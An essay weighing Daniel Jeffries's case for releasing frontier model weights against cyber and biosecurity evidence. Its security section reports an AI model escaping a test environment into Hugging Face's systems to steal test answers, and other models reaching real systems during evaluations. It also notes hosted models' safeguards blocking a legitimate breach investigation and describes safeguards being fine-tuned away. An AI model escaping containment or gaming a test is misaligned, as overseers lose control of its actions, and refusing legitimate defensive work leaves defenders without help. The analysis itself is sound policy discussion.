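# Daniel Jeffries's case for releasing the weights of frontier AI models

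## Jeffries, open weights and the releases he defends

Daniel Jeffries is a technology writer and entrepreneur who argues that AI developers should be free to publish the weights of their most capable models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does, so anyone with a copy of them has the model. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their weights private, and their best models are closed, which means people can use them only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Supporters of open release want anyone to be able to study, adapt and build on a model without asking permission. Critics answer that criminals can download the model too, and that a release can't be undone. The two sides disagree most about frontier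 models, which are among the most capable at the time.

Jeffries came to the question from open-source software. He began working with Linux, the free operating system whose code anyone may read and change, in 1998, when recruiters were telling him that all the jobs were in Solaris, a proprietary rival. He later joined Red Hat, which built its business on Linux, and pitched the system to administrators who were sure that only proprietary software could be safe. He tells this story in his 2023 essay *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* because he thinks the companies and activists who want to keep powerful AI behind a corporate firewall are repeating the administrators' mistake.

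He went on to Stability AI, which published the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022. His title there, CIO, stood for chief intelligence officer rather than the usual chief information officer, he told the podcast host Joey Korenman in *AI: An Artist's Friend or Foe?*. Freethink's contributor page, *Daniel Jeffries*, lists him as chief executive of Kentauros AI and managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an industry group. He publishes his essays in a newsletter, *Future History*.

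Jeffries has a professional stake in open weights. Much of his career has depended on open software, and he now runs a company in a field where free, modifiable models make building cheaper. That doesn't count against his arguments, but it may help explain which problems he notices. When OpenAI's filters wrongly flagged questions about his own experiments on machine reasoning, he took it as a reminder that a supplier can cut a customer off overnight.

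### What a person gets with the weights

In conventional software, a developer writes the logic by hand, but for many tasks nobody can. Jeffries told Korenman that a cat has fur except when it doesn't, and no programmer can turn that into a rule. A neural network instead learns from examples. It starts with more or less random numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts them slightly in whichever direction brings the output closer to the right answer. The result is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text.

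Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the entire model. That is a little over one byte of memory per weight.

Someone who uses a closed model sends text to another company's computers and gets text back. The company sets the price, decides what to filter, and can change or withdraw the model at any time. With the weights, users can run the model on their own machines, even offline, and keep the same version for years. Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy*, a researcher's account of a 2024 release, treats several of the benefits as largely accepted: private data, control over one's own infrastructure, and the savings from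 training one's own models. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, gives the example of a law firm that could train and own a specialised model. Researchers can also study the model's inner workings, which a closed service hides.

The most important freedom that open weights give users is fine-tuning, or training the model further on their own examples. Jeffries's favourite illustration is from early 2025, when critics pointed out that DeepSeek's new model, R1, censored its answers on subjects such as Tibet. The search company Perplexity fine-tuned the model to remove the censorship, published the result and used it in its own search engine. Jeffries says in *How to Build an American DeepSeek and Why We Need It Now* that anyone with a basic knowledge of machine learning can remove that kind of bias in days, and he challenges readers to try the same with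 Claude or GPT.

The example is a good one, but it supports the case against releasing weights as well as the case for it. Fine-tuning can change the habits a developer has trained into a model, and those habits include some of the developer's safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests). A filter that runs as separate software is even easier to remove because the user can switch it off, as people did with Stable Diffusion soon after its release. Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California, complained in a letter to the White House (reproduced by Vote Smart) that the model was open to anyone "without any hard restrictions", and she raised the possibility of export controls.

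A developer also cannot recall a release. Every copy is as good as the original, and the developer has no connection to the machines that hold them. If it later discovers a flaw, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Meta learned this with the first version of Llama, its family of language models, in February 2023. The previous November, it had taken down Galactica, a chatbot for scientists, after three days of criticism for invented references and worse faults. This time it made researchers apply for access. As Goldman recounts, the full model leaked within weeks and spread across 4chan and other forums, and Meta's takedown requests did not contain it. A program called llama.cpp, which its author had put together in an evening, soon let people run the smaller versions at home. The programmer Simon Willison had one working on his laptop the same night he tried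 it, and he dates the movement for running models locally to that program.

The law may be no more help than the technology. In the autumn of 2022 Runway, a company that had helped to develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 of the model on the hosting site Hugging Face. Stability AI called it a leak of its intellectual property and asked the site to remove it. In *Legal issue(s)*, the Hugging Face employee julien-c flagged the model publicly while the site waited for a formal legal request. Runway denied any breach, other users pointed out that the licence on the earlier versions was perpetual and irrevocable, and Stability AI withdrew its request. Stability AI, where Jeffries worked, was one of the companies most openly committed to open release. It told Congress the following year that it released its models openly to promote access for all (Stability AI, 2023).

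### Open weights and open source

Jeffries usually calls all of this open source. Strictly, an open-source model comes with not only its weights but everything a person needs to study, rebuild and modify it. A reader commenting on his 2023 essay wrote that very few of the models people call open source come with their training code and data. The reader compared such a model to a free compiler distributed only as machine code, which people can use for anything but can't build from scratch. The reader added that many of these models, "Llama et al" among them, don't have open-source licences. The comment raises the question of whether Jeffries was defending open weights or open source in the strict sense.

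The essay leans towards full openness. Jeffries wants researchers to be able to share "the model weights and data", and he attacks people who would stop companies from releasing weights, datasets and papers. By 2025, though, he was describing Meta as an open-source champion, even though Meta did not publish its training data. He also applied the open-source label to DeepSeek. Truthdig's *Toward a People's AI* rejects that label for DeepSeek, citing the formal definition. His 2025 essay does not address the discrepancy. His usage is consistent with preferring full openness but defending open weights when a developer offers nothing more, though this is my inference and not his stated position.

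The distinction matters to his case because he relies heavily on the example of Linux. A programmer can read the Linux source code, find a faulty line and fix it, but nobody can read 816 billion numbers that way. Without the training data, nobody outside the company can check what went into them either.

Meta has had the same quarrel with the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that coined the term. In October 2024 the Initiative accused Meta of "confusing" users and "polluting" the vocabulary, and noted that Google and Microsoft had switched to "open weights". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the complaint reminded him of people who insist that only vinyl is good music, and that only a handful of scientific, low-performing models would meet the definition. Clegg may be right that the strict standard excludes nearly everything people use, but the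 Initiative has a point about the licences. Llama 2's licence, for instance, restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a clause aimed at Meta's largest competitors.

### From Llama to Muse

The leak of the first Llama brought Meta criticism, including a letter from two senators in June 2023 about fraud and malware, but also many requests from developers who wanted more. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental research, pressed for a wide release of the next version. Other executives worried about how Meta would make money from a free product, and about its legal position if someone used the model for a hacking spree. Mark Zuckerberg decided in favour of the release. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*).

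Llama 2 still trailed the best closed models. Llama 3 arrived in April 2024, and in June *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an explainer for legislators, counted its 70-billion-weight version among the strongest open models. Llama 3.1 followed in July, and its largest version had 405 billion weights. On several benchmarks it equalled or beat the best models OpenAI and Anthropic were selling, which made it an open-weight frontier model. Zuckerberg compared the release to the rise of Linux, much as Jeffries would have. He also spoke openly about the business reasons. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so it loses less by giving one away than OpenAI would, and having its own model keeps it from depending on a rival's product.

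DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, and it competed with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also published smaller versions made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The smallest had 1.5 billion weights and could run on a recent iPhone, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Open-Source AI and the Future* (2025).

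Meta, meanwhile, began to mix open releases with proprietary ones, and by 2026 its leading model, Muse Spark, was closed. On 10 August 2026 it moved back towards open releases. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes the launch of Muse Glimmer, a family of models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay making the case for American open models. Willison (2026) welcomed Glimmer's standard Apache 2.0 licence as a step up from the "janky" Llama licences.

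Meta kept the promise on 15 October, when it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Chen's (2026) headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, is accurate. The licence has limited commercial terms, which let "many developers", but presumably not all, use the model for free. Meta also gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and judged that the model met the thresholds in its own risk framework.

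By then Meta had just launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced system than Muse Spark that it wants to keep proprietary, Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Of Meta's current Muse language models, Glimmer and Spark 1.2 are open-weight and Wonder is closed. This is compatible with Jeffries's position, since he defends a developer's freedom to publish, which a developer may decline to use. But it means that the company he once held up as America's open champion now withholds the weights of its strongest model.

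### What Jeffries has said about Llama and DeepSeek

Jeffries argues for open weights in general and uses particular models as examples. The open model he cites in his 2023 essay is Stable Diffusion, and he says OpenAI reused part of it in its own image generator. He does not discuss Llama or DeepSeek in the essay. In 2024 he attacked SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in a post on X that is about the bill and its backers rather than particular models.

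He is much more specific in the "American DeepSeek" essay, which OpenAgents' *American DeepSeek?* dates to April 2025. He calls Meta the only American open-source champion and complains that its last model, Llama 3, is a year old and that a "tsunami" of Chinese models has swept it away. This is unfair to Meta because it leaves out Llama 3.1, which was nine months old and much stronger than Llama 3. He expects Llama 4 to be excellent but not enough, since one company cannot keep pace with five or ten Chinese companies each releasing models every month. He finds R1 "shockingly capable" and calls DeepSeek the turning point for AI.

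He admires these models mostly for practical reasons. They are cheap and good enough for most purposes, and a company can alter them to suit itself. He also argues that no developer can buy enough chips to serve everyone who wants to use its model, so it makes sense to publish the weights and let users supply the chips. He puts "safety" in quotation marks and treats it as a tax on everyone who builds on a model. Jeffries doesn't go through a particular model's safety tests in either essay and ask whether that model should have been released, so the evidence on that question has to come from other people.

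Jeffries makes three arguments for releasing weights. The first is that openness makes AI more secure, because when more people can examine a model, someone will find and fix its flaws sooner. The second is that misuse does not justify restricting release, because a few people will abuse any useful tool and developers only find out how after the public has it. The third is that if American developers keep their models closed, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones.

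## The argument that openness makes AI more secure

Jeffries makes his security argument in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*. He probably published it in November 2023, since a link beneath it leads to OpenAI's announcement of its leadership change that month. He claims that when many people can look at a system, they find its flaws, and he says this is exactly why the world's best ciphers are public. He also argues that companies fail to keep the secrets they promise to guard, and that the people who earned the public's trust eventually leave. He thinks developers can't foresee how a technology will go wrong, so they have to release it and watch what happens.

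### Inspection and repair

Public inspection has a good record in ordinary software such as Linux. Researchers can't read a model's weights as programmers read Linux's code, but they can experiment on them. They can run the model on a text, record the numbers it computes internally, change some of them and see how the answer changes. This is interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. Jeffries says open models are leading the way in this field.

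The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research requires access to weights, including work by its own Model Transparency team. This is probably the best support for this part of Jeffries's argument. It doesn't show that the strongest models have to be open, because researchers can learn a lot from weaker ones, and a closed developer can study its own model or invite outside researchers to do so. But invited researchers depend on the developer's goodwill, unlike people who download the weights.

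The comparison with Linux fails when the person running a model benefits from its flaw. A server's owner has a reason to install a security fix because an intruder would harm them. But a criminal running a copy of a model that is willing to help with a crime wants that flaw, and will keep the old version whatever the developer publishes next. Critics of open release worry most about flaws of this kind. Many other flaws, such as insecure code or the censorship that Perplexity removed from R1, hurt the model's users, and for those the argument works about as well as it does for Linux.

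### Ciphers and keys

Jeffries points out that even the algorithms protecting a country's top secrets are public, because more mathematicians can then look for weaknesses. But these algorithms scramble messages using a key, a long random number that the user keeps secret. Cryptographers design them so that someone who knows everything about the algorithm still can't read a message without the key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many to try. If a key leaks, its owner picks a new one.

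A released model has no equivalent of the key, because everything the developer might want to withhold is in the weights, and the developer can't replace them once they are out. If anything, the principle fits a closed model better. The general design of modern language models, the Transformer, is public, as Jeffries mentions, and the weights act as the key. His essay does not address this objection.

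His argument would be stronger if it were about protecting the networks that criminals might use a model to attack. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the method. Hospitals and banks could likewise assume that criminals will get a capable model, and build networks that withstand attacks that use it. This is sensible advice whatever one thinks of open weights, but following it takes time, and the timing of a release determines how much they have.

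### Trusting the company

Jeffries's example of misplaced trust is Equifax, one of the three big American credit-reporting companies, which leaked the personal information of about half the country and kept its role. He argues that organisations are made up of people, who "change, retire, quit, die, get fired and move on", so a company that deserves trust today may not deserve it tomorrow. He also argues that putting a model behind a corporate firewall won't stop someone from stealing it. He calls this approach "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not to know how something works.

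Equifax is an odd example for Jeffries to rest this argument on, because a company's failure to keep its files safe is no reason to post them online. The details of the 2017 breach also fit his argument poorly. The intruders got in through a known flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source toolkit. Its maintainers had published a fix about two months earlier, but the data still leaked because Equifax hadn't installed it.

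Jeffries calls obscurity basically worthless "without tons of other layers of protection", but closed developers have other layers. They can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI lists all of these among the options that a developer permanently loses by publishing the weights. These measures work because the developer runs the model, and they would still work if everyone knew how it was built, so obscurity isn't quite the right word for what closed developers do.

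Jeffries is more convincing when he doubts that companies can contain what they build, and events in 2026 support this better than the Equifax breach does. In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its guardrails off. The model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test, as Willison recounts. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Keeping the weights private did not prevent these incidents, but publishing them would not have done so either, and would let anyone run such a model with the guardrails off.

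### Learning from use

Jeffries's main example of learning from use is ChatGPT. Users posted its mistakes, and OpenAI used them to improve the model and build better guardrails. He also cites OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, an earlier model. The company had worried most about political disinformation, but the most common malicious use was advertising spam. It also hadn't expected people to write programs with the model. Jeffries says that even a million of the best hackers and thieves in one room would not think of all the ways to misuse a system.

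This is a persuasive case for releasing products to the public, but it gives little support for releasing weights, because ChatGPT's weights are closed. OpenAI could learn from its users because their conversations ran on its computers, and it could make one correction that reached everybody. A developer that has published its weights sees only what people choose to report. The best reply is that an open release attracts a wider range of people, who try stranger things, and that the developer can use their discoveries in the next model. That's true, but improving the next model doesn't correct the copies already in use.

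### Mythos and the software left out

The argument was fairly abstract until April 2026, when the hacking skills of AI models became its main test. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, one of them 27 years old. Rather than put the model on general sale, Anthropic shared it with a consortium of technology companies, called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

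Jeffries objected in a comment in May that Glasswing protects a hundred or so chosen projects but not the rest of the world's software, and that defenders therefore need wide access soon. It's a good objection, since attackers won't limit themselves to those projects. But a developer can provide wide access either by publishing the weights or by opening a closed service to many more defenders, and his objection supports either.

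Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, complained instead that Mythos is less special than it looks. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the piece of code containing each one, and showed it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model got a single question and had no tools. All eight spotted Anthropic's flagship flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest had 3.6 billion active weights and cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was much harder. One open model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem, Kimi K2 got part of it, and Qwen3 32B called the code "robust".

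The obvious criticism is that Fort had told the models where to look. A real project can have hundreds of thousands of files, and much of the work is deciding which ones to examine. Fort accepts this, calling his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search and saying that some of the questions contained hints. He answers that well-designed software around a model can narrow down the files, and that this software matters more than the model.

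A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested several of the models on the corrected code three times each, and only GPT-OSS-120b got it right every time. Kimi K2, DeepSeek's R1 and the smallest model raised a false alarm on every run. False reports like these could overwhelm a volunteer who maintains a free program. Finding a flaw also takes a different skill from building a working attack on it. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* compares the two to noticing a weakness in a padlock and making the lockpick. Fort concedes that in constructing attacks, Mythos took a creative step that none of his small models reproduced.

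AISLE builds the kind of system that Fort recommends, so it has a stake in his conclusion, but it also has results. It credits itself with finding three publicly catalogued flaws in one FreeBSD release cycle, and Anthropic with finding three. But AISLE uses a mixture of models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show how much open weights contribute. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how the engineer Niels Provos reproduced Mythos-type findings with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Both are closed models, so his work doesn't show what open weights contribute either.

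Fort's argument is also in tension with Jeffries's. If cheap open models can already do most of the work of finding vulnerabilities, the projects outside Glasswing mainly lack money, staff and good tooling, and releasing a frontier model would not give them those. If they do need the frontier model, attackers would gain from its release too, and withholding it slows both attackers and defenders.

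### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face's response to its own breach is better evidence for Jeffries. The company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using frontier models sold as commercial services. Their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face says in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's data and the passwords and keys in the log never left the company.

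Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack, but OpenAI soon announced that it was one of its own. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His position is unsurprising, since his company hosts open models. Willison similarly called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security.

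Hugging Face itself says the experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The experience is also a weaker argument for releasing frontier weights than it first appears, because GLM-5.2, a decent open model some months behind the best closed ones, was good enough for the job.

Closed developers can also loosen restrictions for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its model. That should reduce the refusals, but it won't help a company that hasn't applied before it discovers a breach, and even approved companies would presumably still have to send their logs to OpenAI. Hugging Face's advice to have a capable model tested and ready on one's own machines therefore still holds.

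Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) makes the general case that open models narrow the gap by giving defenders the same class of tools available to attackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders need AI with offensive skills because developers' safeguards fail against anyone who controls an open-weight model. Critics of open release cite the same failure as a reason not to publish weights, since each release adds another model that safeguards can't restrain.

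### Patches against attacks

Defenders have a great advantage in software because they can copy a fix to every machine in the world at almost no cost, while biology has nothing as quick. Whether wide access to hacking skill makes people safer depends largely on whether they install fixes before attackers use the flaws.

Early signs were fairly good. At the start of November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks, though the NCSC expected one.

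Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers illegally sell access to AI services, so closed models are part of the problem too. The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new and that good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. As in the Equifax breach, known weaknesses were left unfixed, but defenders now have less time to install patches. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on. These officials' observations don't measure how fast anyone patches, but they count against the idea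 that wide access automatically favours defenders.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skill. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In its tests, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated attack against a company network, it matched the older Opus 4.5. The open models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

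A few months is a bigger gap than it sounds. AISI measures how long a human expert would take to do the cyber tasks that a model can reliably finish. In February it estimated that this time was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten the trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months would let closed models finish tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can (2^(L/4.7) for a lead of L months).

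Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows that open models are approaching the best closed models in cyber capabilities but still trail them. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. In April, Mythos had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 could also complete it, but only once in ten tries, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. On a separate test of building attacks from known flaws, the leading models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 of 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

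AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help in every completed run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", which supports Jeffries's point that people are bad at predicting this technology. The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup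 error gave the model a head start.

The test, run with the safeguards off, is a poor guide to what OpenAI's customers can do but a reasonable guide to what people could do with published weights, since anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, people could download one with similar skills between March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, because AISI cautions that its July estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

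AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same capabilities spread without safeguards. Defenders would lose that time if a developer published frontier weights on the day they were ready. Jeffries's complaint about Glasswing is still his side's best answer, because a head start doesn't help the projects that don't get one. After the December result, the NCSC told organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few small projects can do that without help. They would be safer if many more of them had access to closed systems during the months of preparation, and a closed developer could give them that access without publishing the weights.

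## The argument that misuse does not justify restricting release

Jeffries accepts that some people will abuse open models, but says people abuse every useful tool. In his 2023 essay, he points out that Photoshop is legal although people use it to put celebrities' heads on naked bodies, and kitchen knives are legal although people sometimes stab each other with them. He calls it foolish to restrict AI heavily just because a few users will do harm with it.

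Jeffries would regulate dangerous uses of AI but not the models themselves. He thinks self-driving cars, for example, need a higher standard of interpretability and risk assessment because they can kill people, and he complains that the European Union's AI Act puts social media algorithms in the same high-risk class. This approach works for carmakers, because a regulator can inspect a car before it goes on sale, but not for terrorists, who won't seek approval.

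### How bad the worst misuse could be

The comparison with knives is persuasive because a person with a knife can usually hurt only a few people before someone stops them. Governments are much stricter about explosives, which also have plenty of legitimate users, because a single misuse can kill hundreds.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that releasing a model brings benefits worth $1 billion a year, and that people misuse it 1,000 times a year at an average cost of $100,000. The misuse costs $100 million a year, leaving a net benefit of $900 million, and Jeffries is right that it would be foolish to give that up. Now suppose that the release also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. This adds an expected cost of $1 billion a year, so the release now loses $100 million a year.

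The result depends heavily on the probability of a pandemic. At 1 in 100,000, the pandemic would add only $100 million to the yearly cost, and the release would still be well worth it. The break-even point is about 1 in 11,000. Larger benefits would change the answer too. But knowing that 99% of users are harmless, as Jeffries says 99% of knife buyers are, isn't enough to decide whether a release is worth it.

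The probability in this calculation has to be the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a terrorist could learn as much from a search engine or an older open model, the new release adds no risk, even if its answers look alarming. This supports Jeffries's case most for models that are no better than those already available, and much less for frontier models, which by definition can do things that few others can.

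Jeffries would probably answer that the pandemic is imaginary. His evidence that people fear the wrong things is GPT-3, which OpenAI feared would be used for disinformation and which was mostly misused for spam. But one early model's record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 99.9%, so a decade without a pandemic is almost no evidence of safety. And if people are as bad at predicting misuse as Jeffries says, some of the misuse they don't predict could be worse than what they feared.

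### Made-up probabilities

Jeffries dismisses estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. He attributes a figure of 95% to the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and says that it comes from "nowhere". He argues that no formula or statistical model supports any such number, so it is no more real than a probability that aliens will invade tomorrow.

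Jeffries is right that nobody has a formula for the chance of a catastrophe. But he also says that AI is "a risk worth taking", which is a claim about the size of the risk. He supports it with road deaths, which are about 1.35 million a year and which he hopes self-driving cars will cut by half or more. He can count that reduction as a benefit because there are figures for road deaths. If nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, though, he can't know that the benefits outweigh the risk. Leaving that risk out of the comparison treats it as zero, which he also has no way to justify.

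He could still argue that anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to show that it's dangerous. That is a reasonable principle for a free society, but applying it means looking at the evidence rather than dismissing every estimate in advance.

He also argues that free societies let people "take on risk for themselves". People get into cars even though, by his figure, they have a 1 in 93 lifetime chance of dying in one. But the victims of a pandemic haven't chosen the risk. Societies accept that cars kill bystanders too, but they also require licences, insurance and crash tests.

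### Pandemics

Jeffries does not discuss biological weapons in the essay, and he appears not to have answered the biosecurity objection directly anywhere else. He criticizes made-up probabilities that AI will kill everyone, but that is a different danger from a person using AI to start a pandemic. The replies to this objection from his side therefore come from other people.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the objection in a post the company published on 27 July 2026. He worries that biology strongly favours attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Covid vaccines. Amodei presents this as a question to test, not an established fact, and he does not want to ban open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he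 does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The company sells closed models, and this commercial interest is a reason to check Amodei's argument against other people's evidence.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to gather evidence in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They asked 17 people to play bioterrorists who wanted a dangerous virus. The participants questioned both Meta's version of Llama 2, which usually refused, and a modified version, which usually helped. Nobody obtained all the information they needed in one to three hours, although one person came very close. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would enable more people to acquire such viruses.

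The study could not show how much the model added to what people could do with the internet alone, because every participant had both versions of the model and there was no control group without them. Gopal and colleagues themselves say that a sufficiently skilled person could work out several routes from public sources. The experiment did show that the modified model would answer questions that the original refused, but the marginal risk depends on whether those answers let people do something they could not have done otherwise.

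### What novices can do with a model

Later trials measured uplift, or how much a model improves a person's performance on a task. The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

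Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four in the group with models (5.2%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More people succeeded at growing cells with models (69%) than without them (55%), although this difference could be chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

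This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The models tested are also more than a year old.

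The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who used language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with models beat the experts, who had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

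About 90% of the participants said that they had little trouble getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards. The main models in the study were closed. If people could already get this information from closed models in 2025, publishing weights would have added less risk than critics of open release supposed. However, a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards later if it has not published the weights. By August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable was so cautious that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* complained about how quickly it "seizes up" at a biology question.

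The two trials are consistent if beginners lack practical skill more than knowledge. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay defending open models, makes roughly this argument. It compares biological weapons to atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium rather than learning the physics. If knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model that supplied all of it would make the task only slightly easier. The 0.1% is hypothetical, but the laboratory trial supports the general idea.

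The argument is weaker for people who already have the practical skill. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* that in September 2026 Anthropic published what it described as the first public evidence from any AI company of possible misuse for biological weapons. Gounder (2026) says in *Anthropic report* that the five cases involved scientists, about whom trials with novices provide no evidence. Anthropic could find and block these scientists because they were using a closed model.

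### Estimates of the deaths

Several groups have tried to produce the probabilities that Jeffries considers worthless. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical problems. Most of the experts didn't expect models to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

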